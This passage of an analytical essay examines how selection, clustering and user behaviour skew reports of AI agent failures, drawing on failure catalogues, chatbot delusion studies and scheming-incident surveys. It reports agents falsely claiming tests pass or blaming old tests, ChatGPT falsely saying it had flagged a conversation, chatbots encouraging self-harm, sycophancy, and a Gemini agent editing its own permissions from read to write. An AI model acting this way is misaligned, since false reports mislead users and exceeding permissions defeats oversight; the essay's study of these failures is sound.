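| Denied responsibility, then fixed the problem when challenged | 5 | 3 |
| Blamed its own failure on old or unreliable tests | 5 | 5 |

The 95 events do not give a reliable failure rate. Dividing them by the 29 sessions analysed gives 3.3 failures per session, but those were the busiest sessions, where more could go wrong. Dividing by all 4,674 sessions gives 2 per hundred, about 160 times lower, but this treats the 4,645 sessions outside the analysis as faultless. The developer also did not count how often the agent claimed to have finished, which is the denominator for the largest category.

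Even the proportions between failure categories depend partly on the developer. This developer had 343 rule files containing 157 explicit prohibitions. Someone with no rule files would record no cases of an agent ignoring written guidance, however careless the agent was.

Corrections are a convenient signal because they are labels already made by someone who knows the project. But they miss every failure that the user didn't notice, tolerated or quietly fixed by hand. They also miss failures that the user prevented. The developer had learned to expect trouble on complex tasks and usually prevented it by warning the agent beforehand, so the riskiest tasks in the logs tend to be ones where the agent had been told to be careful.

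The checks on the labels also have gaps. The developer judged that about 79% of the events the labelling model flagged were real failures, which would fit 95 out of 120. That figure does not measure how many corrections the search missed. The developer was also the annoyed user, the inventor of the categories and the only human judge.

Haiku caught 45 of the 95 events. Its perfect score on blame-shifting comes from only five cases, and every case in the experiment was a known failure, so the results can't show how often Haiku would raise a false alarm. The scores still suggest that some kinds of failure are easier to detect than others. An agent that blames an old test uses recognisable words, while an agent that ignores the project's design looks like any other agent writing code. The user can spot that second kind of failure because they know the project, which is an advantage of one expert's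 logs over a larger collection labelled by strangers.

The catalogue is good evidence that these failures happened in these sessions, and a useful list for other people to check against. It supports "this happens to me often" only in the everyday sense of "often", and it doesn't compare periods, users or possible causes.

Some of its entries also appear in other reports. Vanik's hook searched for agents calling a failure "pre-existing", and a commenter on Greenblatt's essay complained that Opus 4.6 did this several times a week and almost never checked whether the test had failed before. One person's rule files are unlikely to explain all three reports. But all three people used Claude Code, and users who never had the problem had less reason to write about it.

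### Seven people at METR

METR wasn't looking for failures in its February 2026 analysis. It wanted to know whether transcripts could replace expensive experiments on how much AI speeds people up. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff had produced in January and calculated, for each person and day:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

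METR measured the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed at least one message. To estimate the time without AI, METR had one model summarise the agent's actions. A second model, GPT-5, then read the summary and the code changes and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. The resulting time-savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to about 13.

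METR calls these figures a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pieces of work by one staff member, tasks that wouldn't have happened without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. Staff are also faster at their own specialities than the generic engineer GPT-5 based its estimates on.

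The estimates are rough. When METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones, they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. When several staff members guessed their own speed-up for a few days, every guess was below the calculated figure. The figure for time spent with AI has errors in both directions, since a ten-second message counts as ten minutes, and half an hour spent reading output without typing may count as nothing.

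METR instructed GPT-5 to treat work as successful if the user moved on to something new without complaining. In the invented leap-day session, if the developer had believed the false report "All tests pass" and gone on to the next job, METR's method would have counted the work as a success and credited Claude Code with the time saved. The catalogue of corrections also counts a failure only when the user objects, so both it and METR's estimate of time saved miss failures that the user never noticed.

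The study also shows the risk of generalising from one person. The seven worked for the same organisation and used the same tool in the same month, yet their factors differed almost ninefold. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. If METR had published only that person's logs, readers would have seen a factor of about 13 and could not have known it was exceptional.

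METR's transcripts can support a rough claim about each of the seven people. They can't show what users in general gain, and METR doesn't claim they do. They also can't show how well agents would do on the tasks staff kept for themselves.

### Logs from people whom a chatbot harmed

Programmers who publish their coding logs usually do so because they have a complaint. Logs of conversations that fed a delusion become public after a crisis, through journalists, support groups or lawsuits.

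In one of the best-known cases, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks over three weeks in May 2025 that he had made a major mathematical discovery. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness, and Google's Gemini helped him stop believing it. After The New York Times covered the story, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, contacted Brooks and obtained the full transcript. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that it was longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined.

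Adler had the complete transcript, so he could see what came before each reply and whether the replies that journalists quoted were typical. Fortune reported that he found ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. This claim resembles "All tests pass" but is harder to check, because a coding log would contain the test run, while Brooks's transcript couldn't show whether anything had reached OpenAI.

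Adler's analysis gives detailed support to claims about what ChatGPT did in those three weeks. It can't show how many other people had such conversations, because the case became public for being extreme. OpenAI could count them, but in a passage that Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes, Adler warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Company figures may cover far more people than a newspaper story does, but the company still chooses which figures to release.

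Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 cases rather than one. They recruited participants through a survey advertised from September 2025 to January 2026 and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. Journalists referred some participants. The researchers also thank Brooks for putting them in touch with participants, so the study isn't fully independent of his case.

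The logs contain 391,562 messages. The team read samples of them and defined 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot implying that it is sentient. A Gemini model then labelled every message. In a sample of 560 labels, 77.9% matched the majority of human raters. Agreement varied a lot between behaviours and was barely better than chance for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities.

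The model labelled 15.5% of user messages as showing delusional thinking. It labelled 21.2% of chatbot messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient and 37.5% as attributing grand significance to the user or the conversation. Two researchers read every message the model had flagged for suicide or violence. They confirmed that 69 of 81 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of 133 expressed violent thoughts. They didn't check for messages the model had missed.

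After users disclosed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The results for violence are less clear. Moore and colleagues state in one place that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, and in another that it encouraged or facilitated violence in 17%. Their chart gives 33.3% for encouraging violence and 16.7% for discouraging it, so the 17% may be the discouragement figure reported by mistake, though even that rate of encouragement would be alarming.

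Recruitment limits the study more than labelling errors do. The team excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the presence of delusions in all 19 can't count as a finding. The study also has no comparison group, so readers can't compare the 37.5% figure with how often ChatGPT tells people without delusions that their ideas are momentous. The number of messages doesn't help with this, because they all come from 19 people, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands.

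The researchers also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. Affection from the chatbot may keep people talking, but people who are going to talk for hours may also be more likely to reach the subject of love. The researchers allow for both explanations, and telling them apart would take experiments on how users and models influence each other.

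The study provides strong evidence that these things happened repeatedly to these people. Reporting and interviews corroborated the participants' accounts, and most coding reports lack such corroboration. The study provides almost no evidence about how common such conversations are.

A follow-up, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), tested how other models would respond at the same points in the conversations. It used 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, from 18 of the users. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. The table gives the share of replies that showed each kind of behaviour.

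| Behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Romantic or personal attachment | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, yet when the researchers ran it again, its rates of the behaviour fell by almost half. They had picked these stretches because the original replies showed the behaviour, so new replies from the same model would be expected to show it less often. The rerun also lacked whatever ChatGPT had supplied at the time, such as its built-in instructions and memory of earlier conversations.

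If selection caused the gap, the original logs exaggerate how GPT-4o usually responds in such situations. But if the missing instructions and memory caused it, the rerun understates how the product behaved. Moore and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, but they did find that context matters. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% with 350 more messages of earlier conversation.

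Since every model received the same conversations, the differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are evidence that the model itself affects the outcome, which the original logs alone couldn't show. They are weaker evidence about how GPT-5.4 would treat the same person from the start, because in the test it had to continue a conversation that another model had already steered into delusion. The researchers point out that GPT-5.4 might never have reached that point by itself.

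## How selection and repetition change what a count means

Most readers hear of a failure only if the user notices it, the log survives, the user posts about it, and other people share the post. Most failures drop out at one of these steps, and some kinds drop out much more often than others.

### From a failure to a post

Suppose people run 100 million sessions with a coding agent, and it fails in a particular way in 1 session out of 10,000. That makes 10,000 failures. If users notice 20% of them, still have the log for half of those, and write posts about 10% of the ones they can document, readers can find 100 posts, covering 1% of the failures.

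A hundred posts with screenshots would persuade many people that the failure is common, although it occurs in only 0.01% of sessions. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) makes the same point about news coverage. If one in a thousand of China's billion people were a robber, a hostile writer could cite a million true examples without showing anything about Chinese people in general. The post opens with a long list of real crimes by cardiologists, and its author then admits to picking the profession more or less at random.

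You can't infer the failure rate from the number of posts, because that number also depends on how often people post. Across 100 million sessions, a failure that occurs in 1 of 1,000 sessions and is posted 0.1% of the time produces 100 posts. So does a failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 sessions and is posted 1% of the time. Posts can even rank failures in the wrong order. If an agent deletes files 10,000 times and 1% of affected users post about it, that produces 100 posts. If it makes 100,000 false claims about tests, but so few people notice that only 0.01% of cases are posted, that produces 10 posts, even though this failure is ten times as common.

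In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) show the later steps in practice. They searched X for evidence of scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users don't share, and of related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. The search covered the five months to 12 March 2026.

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Posts with an image or chat link that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
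| Posts that a cheap language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The final count depends heavily on the scoring threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. The researchers also say that accurately estimating how prone models are to scheming would require knowing how many interactions gave a model the chance to scheme without it doing so, which posts on X can't show.

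Companies' disclosures are similarly selective. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 26 cases, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The public cases include seven times as many from Anthropic as from OpenAI, but that may be only because Anthropic published more.

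Drug regulators have long dealt with voluntary reports of this kind. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance explicitly advises against using the rate of such reports to state how common a side effect is.

### How far a report should change an estimate

A likelihood ratio measures how well a piece of evidence separates two hypotheses:

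likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true

Multiplying the odds of A against B by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves them where they were.

Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. With 100 million sessions and 1% of failures posted, the higher rate would produce about 1,000 posts and the lower rate about 100. At least one post is almost certain at either rate, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, and someone who reads one alarming post learns almost nothing about which rate is right.

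Now suppose a researcher picks a user before knowing anything about their sessions, reads 100 of them and finds three failures. A predicts 0.1 failures in 100 sessions and B predicts 0.01. If the sessions are independent, the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing k failures when λ are expected:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The likelihood ratio is therefore (0.1 / 0.01)³ × e^(−0.09), or about 914. A reader who had thought B ten times as plausible as A should now favour A by about 91 to 1.

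The same reports can support opposite conclusions, depending on how they were selected. Zack M. Davis's 2019 essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had planned to report those three flips whatever the results, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 89%. If they report every head and never mention tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability falls to 6%.

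A reader who knows the reporting rule can correct for it. "I checked all 200 of my March sessions and found 14 false test reports" is therefore much more informative than the same 14 reports alone.

The figure of 914 still needs careful interpretation, because three failures in 100 sessions would be very unlikely under either rate. Under A, the probability is about 0.015%. If this user's own rate were 3%, it would be about 22%, nearly 1,500 times higher. The three failures are better evidence that this user is unusual than that the rate for everyone is 1 in 1,000.

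### Why one user's sessions count for less

Sessions from one user tend to resemble each other because they share a codebase, a set of standing instructions and a way of asking. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that much of the risk of a bad behaviour often comes from the few queries most likely to produce it. A developer who makes similar requests every day may keep sending one of those queries, or may never send one.

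The intraclass correlation, r, measures how alike one user's sessions are. It is the share of variation that lies between users rather than between one user's sessions. Zhao and colleagues made the same calculation with models in place of users. r is 0 when a user's sessions are no more alike than sessions from different people, and 1 when they all turn out the same way. Miller notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that a perfectly correlated cluster counts as a single observation.

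For values in between, survey statisticians use the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, credits it to Kish. With m sessions from each user:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions that would give as much information about the population's rate. At r = 0.1, one user's logs are equivalent to the following numbers of independent sessions.

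| Sessions from one user | Design effect | Equivalent independent sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 100.9 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000.9 | 10.0 |

However long the user keeps logging, their sessions are never equivalent to more than 1/r independent ones, which here is 10. Ten sessions from each of 100 users would also total 1,000, but they would be equivalent to about 526 independent ones.

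An r of 0.1 is plausible for coding agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) grouped agent sessions by repository (where a project's code is stored) and found correlations of 0.155, 0.082 and 0.153 for its measures of divergence, omission and repair. If sessions from the same user were equally correlated, 1,000 of them would carry as much information as 6 to 12 independent sessions. But grouping by user is different from grouping by repository, and r could be much higher or lower for other kinds of failure.

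Clustering also affects much larger datasets. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) analysed code changes proposed by agents and found that allowing for clustering by repository made some margins of error up to 14 times wider. Since a margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a 14-fold increase is like keeping only about one in 200 observations. In *VeeReview* (2026), one repository supplies 24.8% of the agents' work. In one large log study, a single user accounts for almost half of the severe cases.

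How researchers treat clustering can decide a study's conclusion. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compared how soon developers changed human-written code and code written by Devin, a coding agent. Either 15 or 3 of the analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner, depending on which of three methods the researchers used to calculate uncertainty.

Clustering also shrinks the likelihood ratio of 914. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes a model in which each cluster has its own success rate, which varies around an overall average. If each user is treated as a cluster, with r = 0.1 under both hypotheses, the ratio for three failures in 100 sessions falls to about 10. The first failure already gives the researcher good reason to think this user is prone to failures, so the second and third add little evidence. The remaining ratio roughly reflects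 that failure-prone users are ten times as common under A as under B.

The same model shows why it matters that the researcher picked the user in advance. Suppose a million people run 100 sessions each and the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If all the sessions were independent, about one user in six million would have three or more failures, so probably none of the million would. With r = 0.1, about 1,070 would. Any of them could publish an accurate report that the agent failed in at least 3% of their sessions. Since the higher overall rate would also produce many such users, the existence of one again has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

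One user's logs can't reveal what r is. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) uses a multilevel model, which separates differences between groups from variation within them. For users, the model would look like this:

result of a session = population average + this user's difference from it + variation between the user's sessions

Logs from one user can show only the sum of the first two terms. If a developer finds false test reports in 7% of sessions, the population average could be 7% and the developer typical, or the average could be 0.5% and the developer 6.5 points above it. Another thousand sessions would measure the 7% more precisely but wouldn't show how to divide it. The developer can calculate how much their own projects or weeks differ, but estimating r between users requires sessions from several users, preferably dozens.

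This weakness applies only to claims about other people. If a developer wants to know how often the agent fails them, a thousand of their own sessions are far better evidence than a thousand from strangers. They still have to check whether failures in the logs share a cause, since 14 false reports from one broken test script are closer to one event than to 14.

### When the log shows no failures

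A user who has never seen a failure can put an upper limit on its rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent sessions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 sessions with no failures, the 95% upper limit is about 1.5%, so the user can rule out a rate of 1 in 20 but not 1 in 100.

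*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to safety tests, where a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still answer harmfully up to 0.57% of the time. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of passing a 313-prompt test. To bring that chance below 5%, the test would need about 3,000 prompts. A laboratory can therefore test honestly and find nothing, while users find the failure within hours of release. Jones and colleagues point out that tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

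The limit also depends on what counts as one observation. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) bases its verdict on 20 physical components with no false detections, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Counting each component separately under each operating condition gives no false detections in 54 observations and lowers the limit to 5.4%, although there are still only 20 components.

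For a power user, the gap can be much larger. A thousand clean sessions put the upper limit on that user's own rate at 0.3%, if the sessions are independent of each other. For the population, at r = 0.1, they are worth about ten independent sessions, and the limit is about 26%. (At such small numbers the exact calculation gives a lower figure than 3/n.)

All these limits assume that the user would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting its finding of no harm. If a developer catches only a quarter of false test reports, the limit after a thousand sessions with no known case is 1.2% rather than 0.3%.

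A lack of reports from a very large population can be strong evidence that a failure is rare. In the example with 100 million sessions, if people post 1% of failures and nobody has posted any, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million. This works only for failures that people notice and talk about, such as a wiped hard drive. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries, where a lack of reports is stronger evidence if 99% of residents responded than if 10% did.

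### Trends that appear afterwards

If a developer runs 40 sessions a week and the agent fails in a steady 5% of them, the average is two failures a week, but about one week in 20 will have five or more. Among 10,000 developers like this, about 500 will have five or more failures in any given week, and each can truthfully report more than double their average.

The following week, most of them will be back to about two. This is regression to the mean. A result picked for being extreme is usually followed by a more ordinary one. If the developers changed a setting after the bad week, they are likely to credit the change. The same effect may explain part of the drop when Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o.

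An unusually good starting period has the opposite effect, making an ordinary later period look like a decline. The monthly counts from the Loss of Control Observatory, which grew out of work by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, may be an example. In August 2026, The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported the Observatory's latest count. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the exact figures in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026): 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 so far that year.

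July's count was nearly double June's but slightly below the 319 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted between 9 February and 12 March, assuming the observatory still counted the same way. If the yearly total runs to the end of July, the months from January to May averaged 240 incidents. In that case, June was unusually quiet, and much of the July increase was a return to a more typical level.

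The original study found a steeper rise, from 65 incidents in its first month to 319 in its last. The researchers calculated that chance variation from day to day would almost never produce such an increase. That establishes that the count rose, but the count is a product of three things:

incidents found = sessions × failure rate × chance that a failure leads to a credible post

If the number of sessions tripled and the chance of a credible post rose by 60%, the count would grow 4.8-fold with no change in the models. The researchers tried to allow for changes in posting by comparing incidents with all the posts their first model had flagged, which rose only 1.7-fold. This rules out more discussion of scheming as the sole explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that more people may have been running agents, or that they may have become better at documenting what went wrong.

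Power users can also find a trend by accident when they choose where to divide their logs. Someone with twelve weeks of logs can split them into "before" and "after" at eleven points between weeks. If they look at the graph first and choose the point where the difference is largest, an ordinary significance test will be too easy to pass, because it assumes they chose the date in advance. An outside event, such as a model release, gives a better dividing line, provided the user didn't try several releases to find one that fitted.

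Trying many measures causes the same problem. If nothing has changed and a user tests 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison the user ran, including those they might prefer to leave out. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, requires the strongest of 20 results to have a p-value of 0.0025 or less, instead of the usual 0.05.

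Measures taken from the same logs are rarely independent, which makes a long list of symptoms look more convincing than it should. In Vanik's analysis, an agent that reads less will have both fewer reads per edit and more edits without a recent read, so finding both is only slightly better evidence than finding one.

A detector built after failures begin can show a rising trend even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Vanik's phrase-catching script is an extreme case because it couldn't fire before he installed it, but searching the old logs doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an agent makes 100 excuses in February and 100 in March, in slightly different words. A user who compiles a list of phrases from the March excuses might catch 80 of those and only 30 of February's. The count would rise by 167% even though the number of excuses stayed the same.

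### What survives selection

One genuine log of an agent doing something shows that the agent can do it, however many logs the user searched and however many other users never saw it. It therefore refutes a claim that the behaviour never happens. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call their best cases "real-world proofs of existence", and several concern behaviour that researchers had previously documented mainly in experiments.

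A log can also show how a failure happened. In one of their cases, a Gemini agent edited the file that controlled its own permissions on GitHub, changing "contents: read" to "contents: write". The edit shows how the agent got round the restriction, so the project's owner can stop it from editing the file without first learning how often this happens. Cherny's discovery that JamesSwift's failing turns contained no reasoning is valuable for the same reason, though with only five sessions it was a possible cause, not yet a confirmed one.

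Motives are harder to establish. The researchers acknowledge that many of the more harmful incidents, such as deleted databases, may have been mistakes rather than scheming. They also advise caution with cases that rely mainly on the model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

An existence proof requires the log to be genuine and correctly understood, which is harder to guarantee in a large search. If one in 1,000 of the 183,420 flagged posts were fake or misunderstood but still passed the scoring, they would make up about 183 of the 895 that passed, or one in five. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to the original chat more reliable than screenshots, because users can't doctor them. They had more than a screenshot for the one incident that scored 8 out of 9, the highest score they gave. An agent had published a blog post attacking a volunteer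 who rejected its code. The volunteer documented what happened, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained nothing designed to provoke the attack.

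## How the user shapes the behaviour being reported

If the owner of that agent had told it to be vindictive, the attack on the volunteer would have been much weaker evidence about the model. A user's messages, rules and set-up reach the model along with the task, and they can help produce the behaviour the user reports. This is called user-induced behaviour, but people use the term for four different situations.

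Suppose a developer complains that an agent keeps undoing its own correct work. The developer may be causing this by telling the agent that the work is wrong. The tasks may expose a weakness that anyone with similar tasks would run into. The developer may have so many rules about undoing work that the agent is bound to break one occasionally. Or the agent may do this to everybody, and this developer checks more carefully than most.

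The log could look the same in all four situations, but the remedies differ, and so does how often other users are likely to see the problem. Experiments that keep the model fixed and vary the user's side give some idea of how much the user can affect the model's behaviour.

### Giving a task in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from standard tests into pieces. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. A model received either the whole instruction at once or one piece per turn from a simulated user. In one arithmetic problem, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

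The researchers ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, with an average relative drop of 39%. On the coding tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.4% to 68.1%. When they put all the pieces into a single message, models scored 95.1% of what they had scored on the original instruction. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the information over several turns, not from the rewording.

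Laban and colleagues also measured how much the scores varied between runs of the same instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by only 16%, but unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same conversation differed by about 50 points on average. The models could usually still do the task, but they often answered too early, guessed the missing details and then built on their own wrong answers. A single replay is therefore nearly useless as a test, because a developer who replays a failed conversation with clearer wording and sees it succeed may just have got a good run.

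Splitting the instructions across two messages was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models tested for this. Restating all the requirements at the end only partly helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% when it received complete instructions, 59.1% when it received them in pieces, and 76.6% when a restatement followed the pieces.

The simulated users were in some ways easier to deal with than real ones, since they never changed their minds and always supplied all the information by the end. In the 2026 version of the paper, Laban and colleagues point out that the scoring also favoured conversations where the user gave the instructions in pieces, because it credited the model with the best of its several answers. But the models couldn't run their code, whereas a coding agent may discover a wrong guess when a test fails.

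Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team reran the experiment, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

The effect seems smaller for coding agents on longer jobs. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) gave agents the same tasks through either a neutral simulated user or a more realistic one, who took about twice as many turns with the two strongest models. With the realistic user, the share of tasks completed fell from 29.3% to 25.3% for GPT 5.5 and from 29.3% to 22.7% for Opus 4.8, but rose from 13.3% to 14.7% for Kimi K2.6. These percentages fit a set of 75 tasks. If there were 75, and each agent tried each task once, the differences are three tasks, five tasks and one task, which could easily be chance.

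These experiments matter for anyone comparing two models or two months in their own logs. A developer who stops writing careful specifications and starts sending requirements as they think of them could see worse results for that reason alone. This is an interaction-style confound, meaning that a difference in how the person used the model could explain a difference they attribute to the model.

### Wording and tone

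The wording of a request can change the result even when the request contains all the necessary information. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reworded requests to email assistants and used another model to check that each new version still asked for the same thing. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 52.7% of conversations with the original wording. Indirect requests, which hint at what the user wants, lowered this by 22.4 percentage points, and formal requests lowered it by 13.9.

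The agents mostly left work undone. On another set of tasks, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent used no tools from 0.4% to 12.2%. Someone who writes formally might log this as laziness, without realising that the agent completes a colleague's blunter requests.

The evidence about anger is much weaker. Requests that expressed frustration, stress or urgency lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's success by 8.7 points on the first set of tasks and 8.5 on the second, but only the second result was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues made 42 comparisons for this model without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about two should have reached significance by chance. On the first set, a control that only shortened the request lowered the model's success by 9.0 points. GPT-5.4 mini did slightly better on that set with emotional requests than with the originals.

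Studies of exam-style questions disagree about whether rudeness helps or hurts. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) rewrote 50 questions in five tones and found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% correctly when the user was very rude and 80.8% when the user was very polite, a difference of about two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout and found the opposite tendency, but most of its comparisons weren't significant and the effects nearly vanished when it pooled subjects. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) covered 22,500 prompts and responses in three languages and found that the effect of politeness depended on both the language and the model. These studies give a power user little basis for blaming a month of bad code on their own rudeness.

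Tone has a clearer effect on how the model behaves towards the user than on how well it does the task. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, simulated customers who became abusive when an agent failed or took too long. They made sure the angry customers still gave the agent everything it needed. All five models apologised far more, but the effect on their task performance varied. On booking tasks, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell only from 92.7% to 90.7%, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 62.6% to 47.5%.

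Shim and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which the agent's apologies use up time, the delay makes the customer angrier, and the agent apologises again. Their agents had a limit of 30 steps, so every apology left fewer steps for the booking. Most coding sessions have no limit that tight, so the same amount of apologising might only annoy the user.

Emotion may also affect how willing a model is to disagree. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that adding emotional context made models more sycophantic (excessively agreeable) when people described conflicts in which they might have been at fault.

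### Memory and earlier messages

A model may have months of material about a power user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, so a reply that suggested no wrongdoing counted as sycophantic.

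The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile (a summary of the student that a model extracted from the conversations). The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
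| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply mattered more than anything the students had said. If so, a user who reports that a chatbot flatters them may be describing the effect of a memory feature that somebody else designed. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and also found that they may increase sycophancy.

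Some of the effect had nothing to do with the student. Conversations that contained no information about any user still raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. What the earlier messages contain probably matters more than how many there are. According to Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, Prasad ran 80,433 trials on six models and found that whether the earlier messages leaned towards agreement or correction mattered much more than their length.

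A model's own mistakes are also part of its context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models repeated a simple step many times, looking up numbers and adding them to a running total. They made more errors when their earlier errors were visible, and did better when the researchers kept only the most recent turns. Asking the model to check its work didn't fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that letting models reason before answering removed the effect in that experiment, so it may be less of a problem for current agents, which usually reason.

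In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers from the user or from themselves. More than 75% of their mistakes repeated a wrong answer already in the conversation. That figure needs to be compared with chance, because each question has only three wrong options. If two of them had already appeared, picking a wrong option at random would repeat one of them two-thirds of the time.

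Failures in the logs can cluster within a session. An agent that guesses the wrong database in the third turn may make six more errors as a result, and the user might have avoided most of them by starting a new session.

### Rules and the chances to break them

The developer who catalogued 95 corrections had 157 explicit prohibitions in rule files. If an agent follows each applicable rule with probability p, and the rules are independent, then with k rules:

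probability of breaking at least one = 1 − pᵏ

If an agent has a 99% chance of following each rule in a session, independently of the others, it will break at least one rule in 9.6% of sessions with 10 rules and 79% of sessions with 157. Two developers with equally compliant agents could therefore log very different failure rates because one wrote more rules. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a rule about database changes can't be broken in a session that doesn't involve the database.

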